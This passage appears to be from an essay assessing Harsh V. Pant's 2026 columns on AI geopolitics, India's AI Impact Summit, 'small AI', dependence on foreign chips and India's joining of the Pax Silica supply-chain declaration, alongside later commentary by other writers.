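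Pant's nuclear comparison captures the rivalry, but it makes India's position look harder than he acknowledges. India had already built its own weapons when it won its exemption from the nuclear trade rules, whereas its whole AI effort depends on chips from foreign suppliers. Pant also leaves out the questions of deterrence and command that occupied him in 2008, so readers learn how important AI is but not much about how governments might manage it.

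The other column, *The AI Impact Summit 2026* (Pant, 2026), written for *The Telegraph*, is more hopeful. Pant welcomes India's attempt to move the discussion from safety and competition to who benefits, who is left out and who makes the rules. He stresses that this was the first major AI summit in the Global South. Safe and trustworthy AI remained on the agenda as one of seven themes, which also included wider access to compute and data, health care and farming.

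Pant is especially interested in "small AI", by which he means affordable systems that work in many languages and with poor internet connections. Such systems could help predict disease outbreaks or advise farmers. He thinks they challenge the assumption that progress in AI requires enormous amounts of compute.

He also acknowledges that India has modest computing power compared with the leading countries, relies on foreign chips, and has yet to show that it can implement its own data protection rules. He argues that a government that promotes trustworthy AI abroad needs coherent regulation at home, and he warns that the summit could raise hopes beyond what India's infrastructure and finances can support.

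One column describes a struggle for power and the other a plan to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. The two are compatible because Pant treats fairness partly as a strategy. A country that cannot outspend the United States or China has good reason to promote cheaper systems and seek support from others in the same position. He calls the emphasis on small AI "geopolitical positioning" as well as development policy, and he compares India's "third way" on AI to its wider foreign policy.

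It is less clear how India would persuade the strongest countries to accept the rules it favours. Pant argued in 2008 that institutions reflect the distribution of power. If compute is now a source of power, the same reasoning suggests that the United States and China will have the largest say over AI, whatever the host of a summit wants. Pant answers that countries that act early can shape later institutions, but he gives no example of one doing so from a weak position. Small AI could help Indian farmers a great deal without reducing the country's dependence on imported chips.

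In the NDTV column, Pant warns of cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, disinformation, surveillance and job losses from automation. He also worries about the energy and water that data centres use. In *The Telegraph* he adds algorithmic bias, a serious problem in a society as diverse as India's.

Neither column discusses the possibility that humans could lose control of AI systems. Pant does mention that earlier summits prioritised existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), and he refers to "abstract anxieties" about safety. He uses that phrase to describe what the Indian government wanted to move away from, so it is hard to tell how far it is also his own judgement. Both columns are short and cover a single event, so the omission does not show what he thinks about loss of control.

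### Replies and later developments

Singh (2026), an associate fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, gave a favourable assessment of the summit that April. Singh concluded that it had established development and the spread of AI to ordinary users as legitimate aims of international cooperation that governments can pursue before they have dealt with safety. This supports Pant's hope that India could change the subject of international discussions on AI, but it does not show that poorer countries gained any compute. Singh also identified work that still needs money, including the community and language projects that produce good datasets. Pant's multilingual small AI would depend on such data.

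By the autumn, fears about more powerful AI systems had led to calls for a slowdown. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said that India was not yet developing the most advanced systems, so its more immediate concerns were adopting AI widely and managing the consequences. Pant had similarly prioritized practical uses in February.

*Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a Business Standard opinion column named after the Indian principle of non-violence, made the opposite case on the same day, 1 October. It argued that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. India does not build the most advanced systems, but that is a weak reason to leave the subject to others, because a failure abroad could still harm Indians. Pant's own chapter on missile defence makes a similar point about an earlier technology. India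 had no part in the American decision to build a shield, but it had to work out how the shield would affect Chinese and Pakistani arsenals.

On 20 February, three days after Pant's columns, India joined Pax Silica, which Onmanorama's *India joins US-led Pax Silica amid push for stronger bilateral ties* (2026) describes as an American-led alliance to secure supply chains for critical minerals and AI. Other members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, calls it a declaration, seemingly focused on semiconductors. A declaration would normally leave India freer than an alliance. Joining fits Pant's advice to seek supplies through like-minded countries. Whether it also fits his warning against getting locked into a technological bloc depends on what the members have to do.

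India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, expressed a similar view on 3 December, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). Many people in Indian foreign policy circles hold this view, so the resemblance to Pant's February advice is not evidence that Pant influenced him.

Pant has no known comment on Pax Silica. The February columns are his latest known articles devoted to AI, though he writes often for many outlets and may have published others since. In May Pant, vice president of the Observer Research Foundation, wrote in the Indian magazine *Open* about Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing. The headline called a reset between the US and China an illusion and did not mention AI.

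Pant's most recent known piece on technology concerns Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. The Indian research institute IMPRI lists it without a date above an article on the French president's February visit, so it probably appeared later in 2026. Musk had publicly attacked Indian regulators over delays in approving the service. Pant defended the government's right to regulate and accused Musk of the sense of entitlement common among technology billionaires. In the NDTV column, he had written about AI mainly as a contest between states, whereas the Starlink piece deals with a private company's challenge to India's sovereignty.
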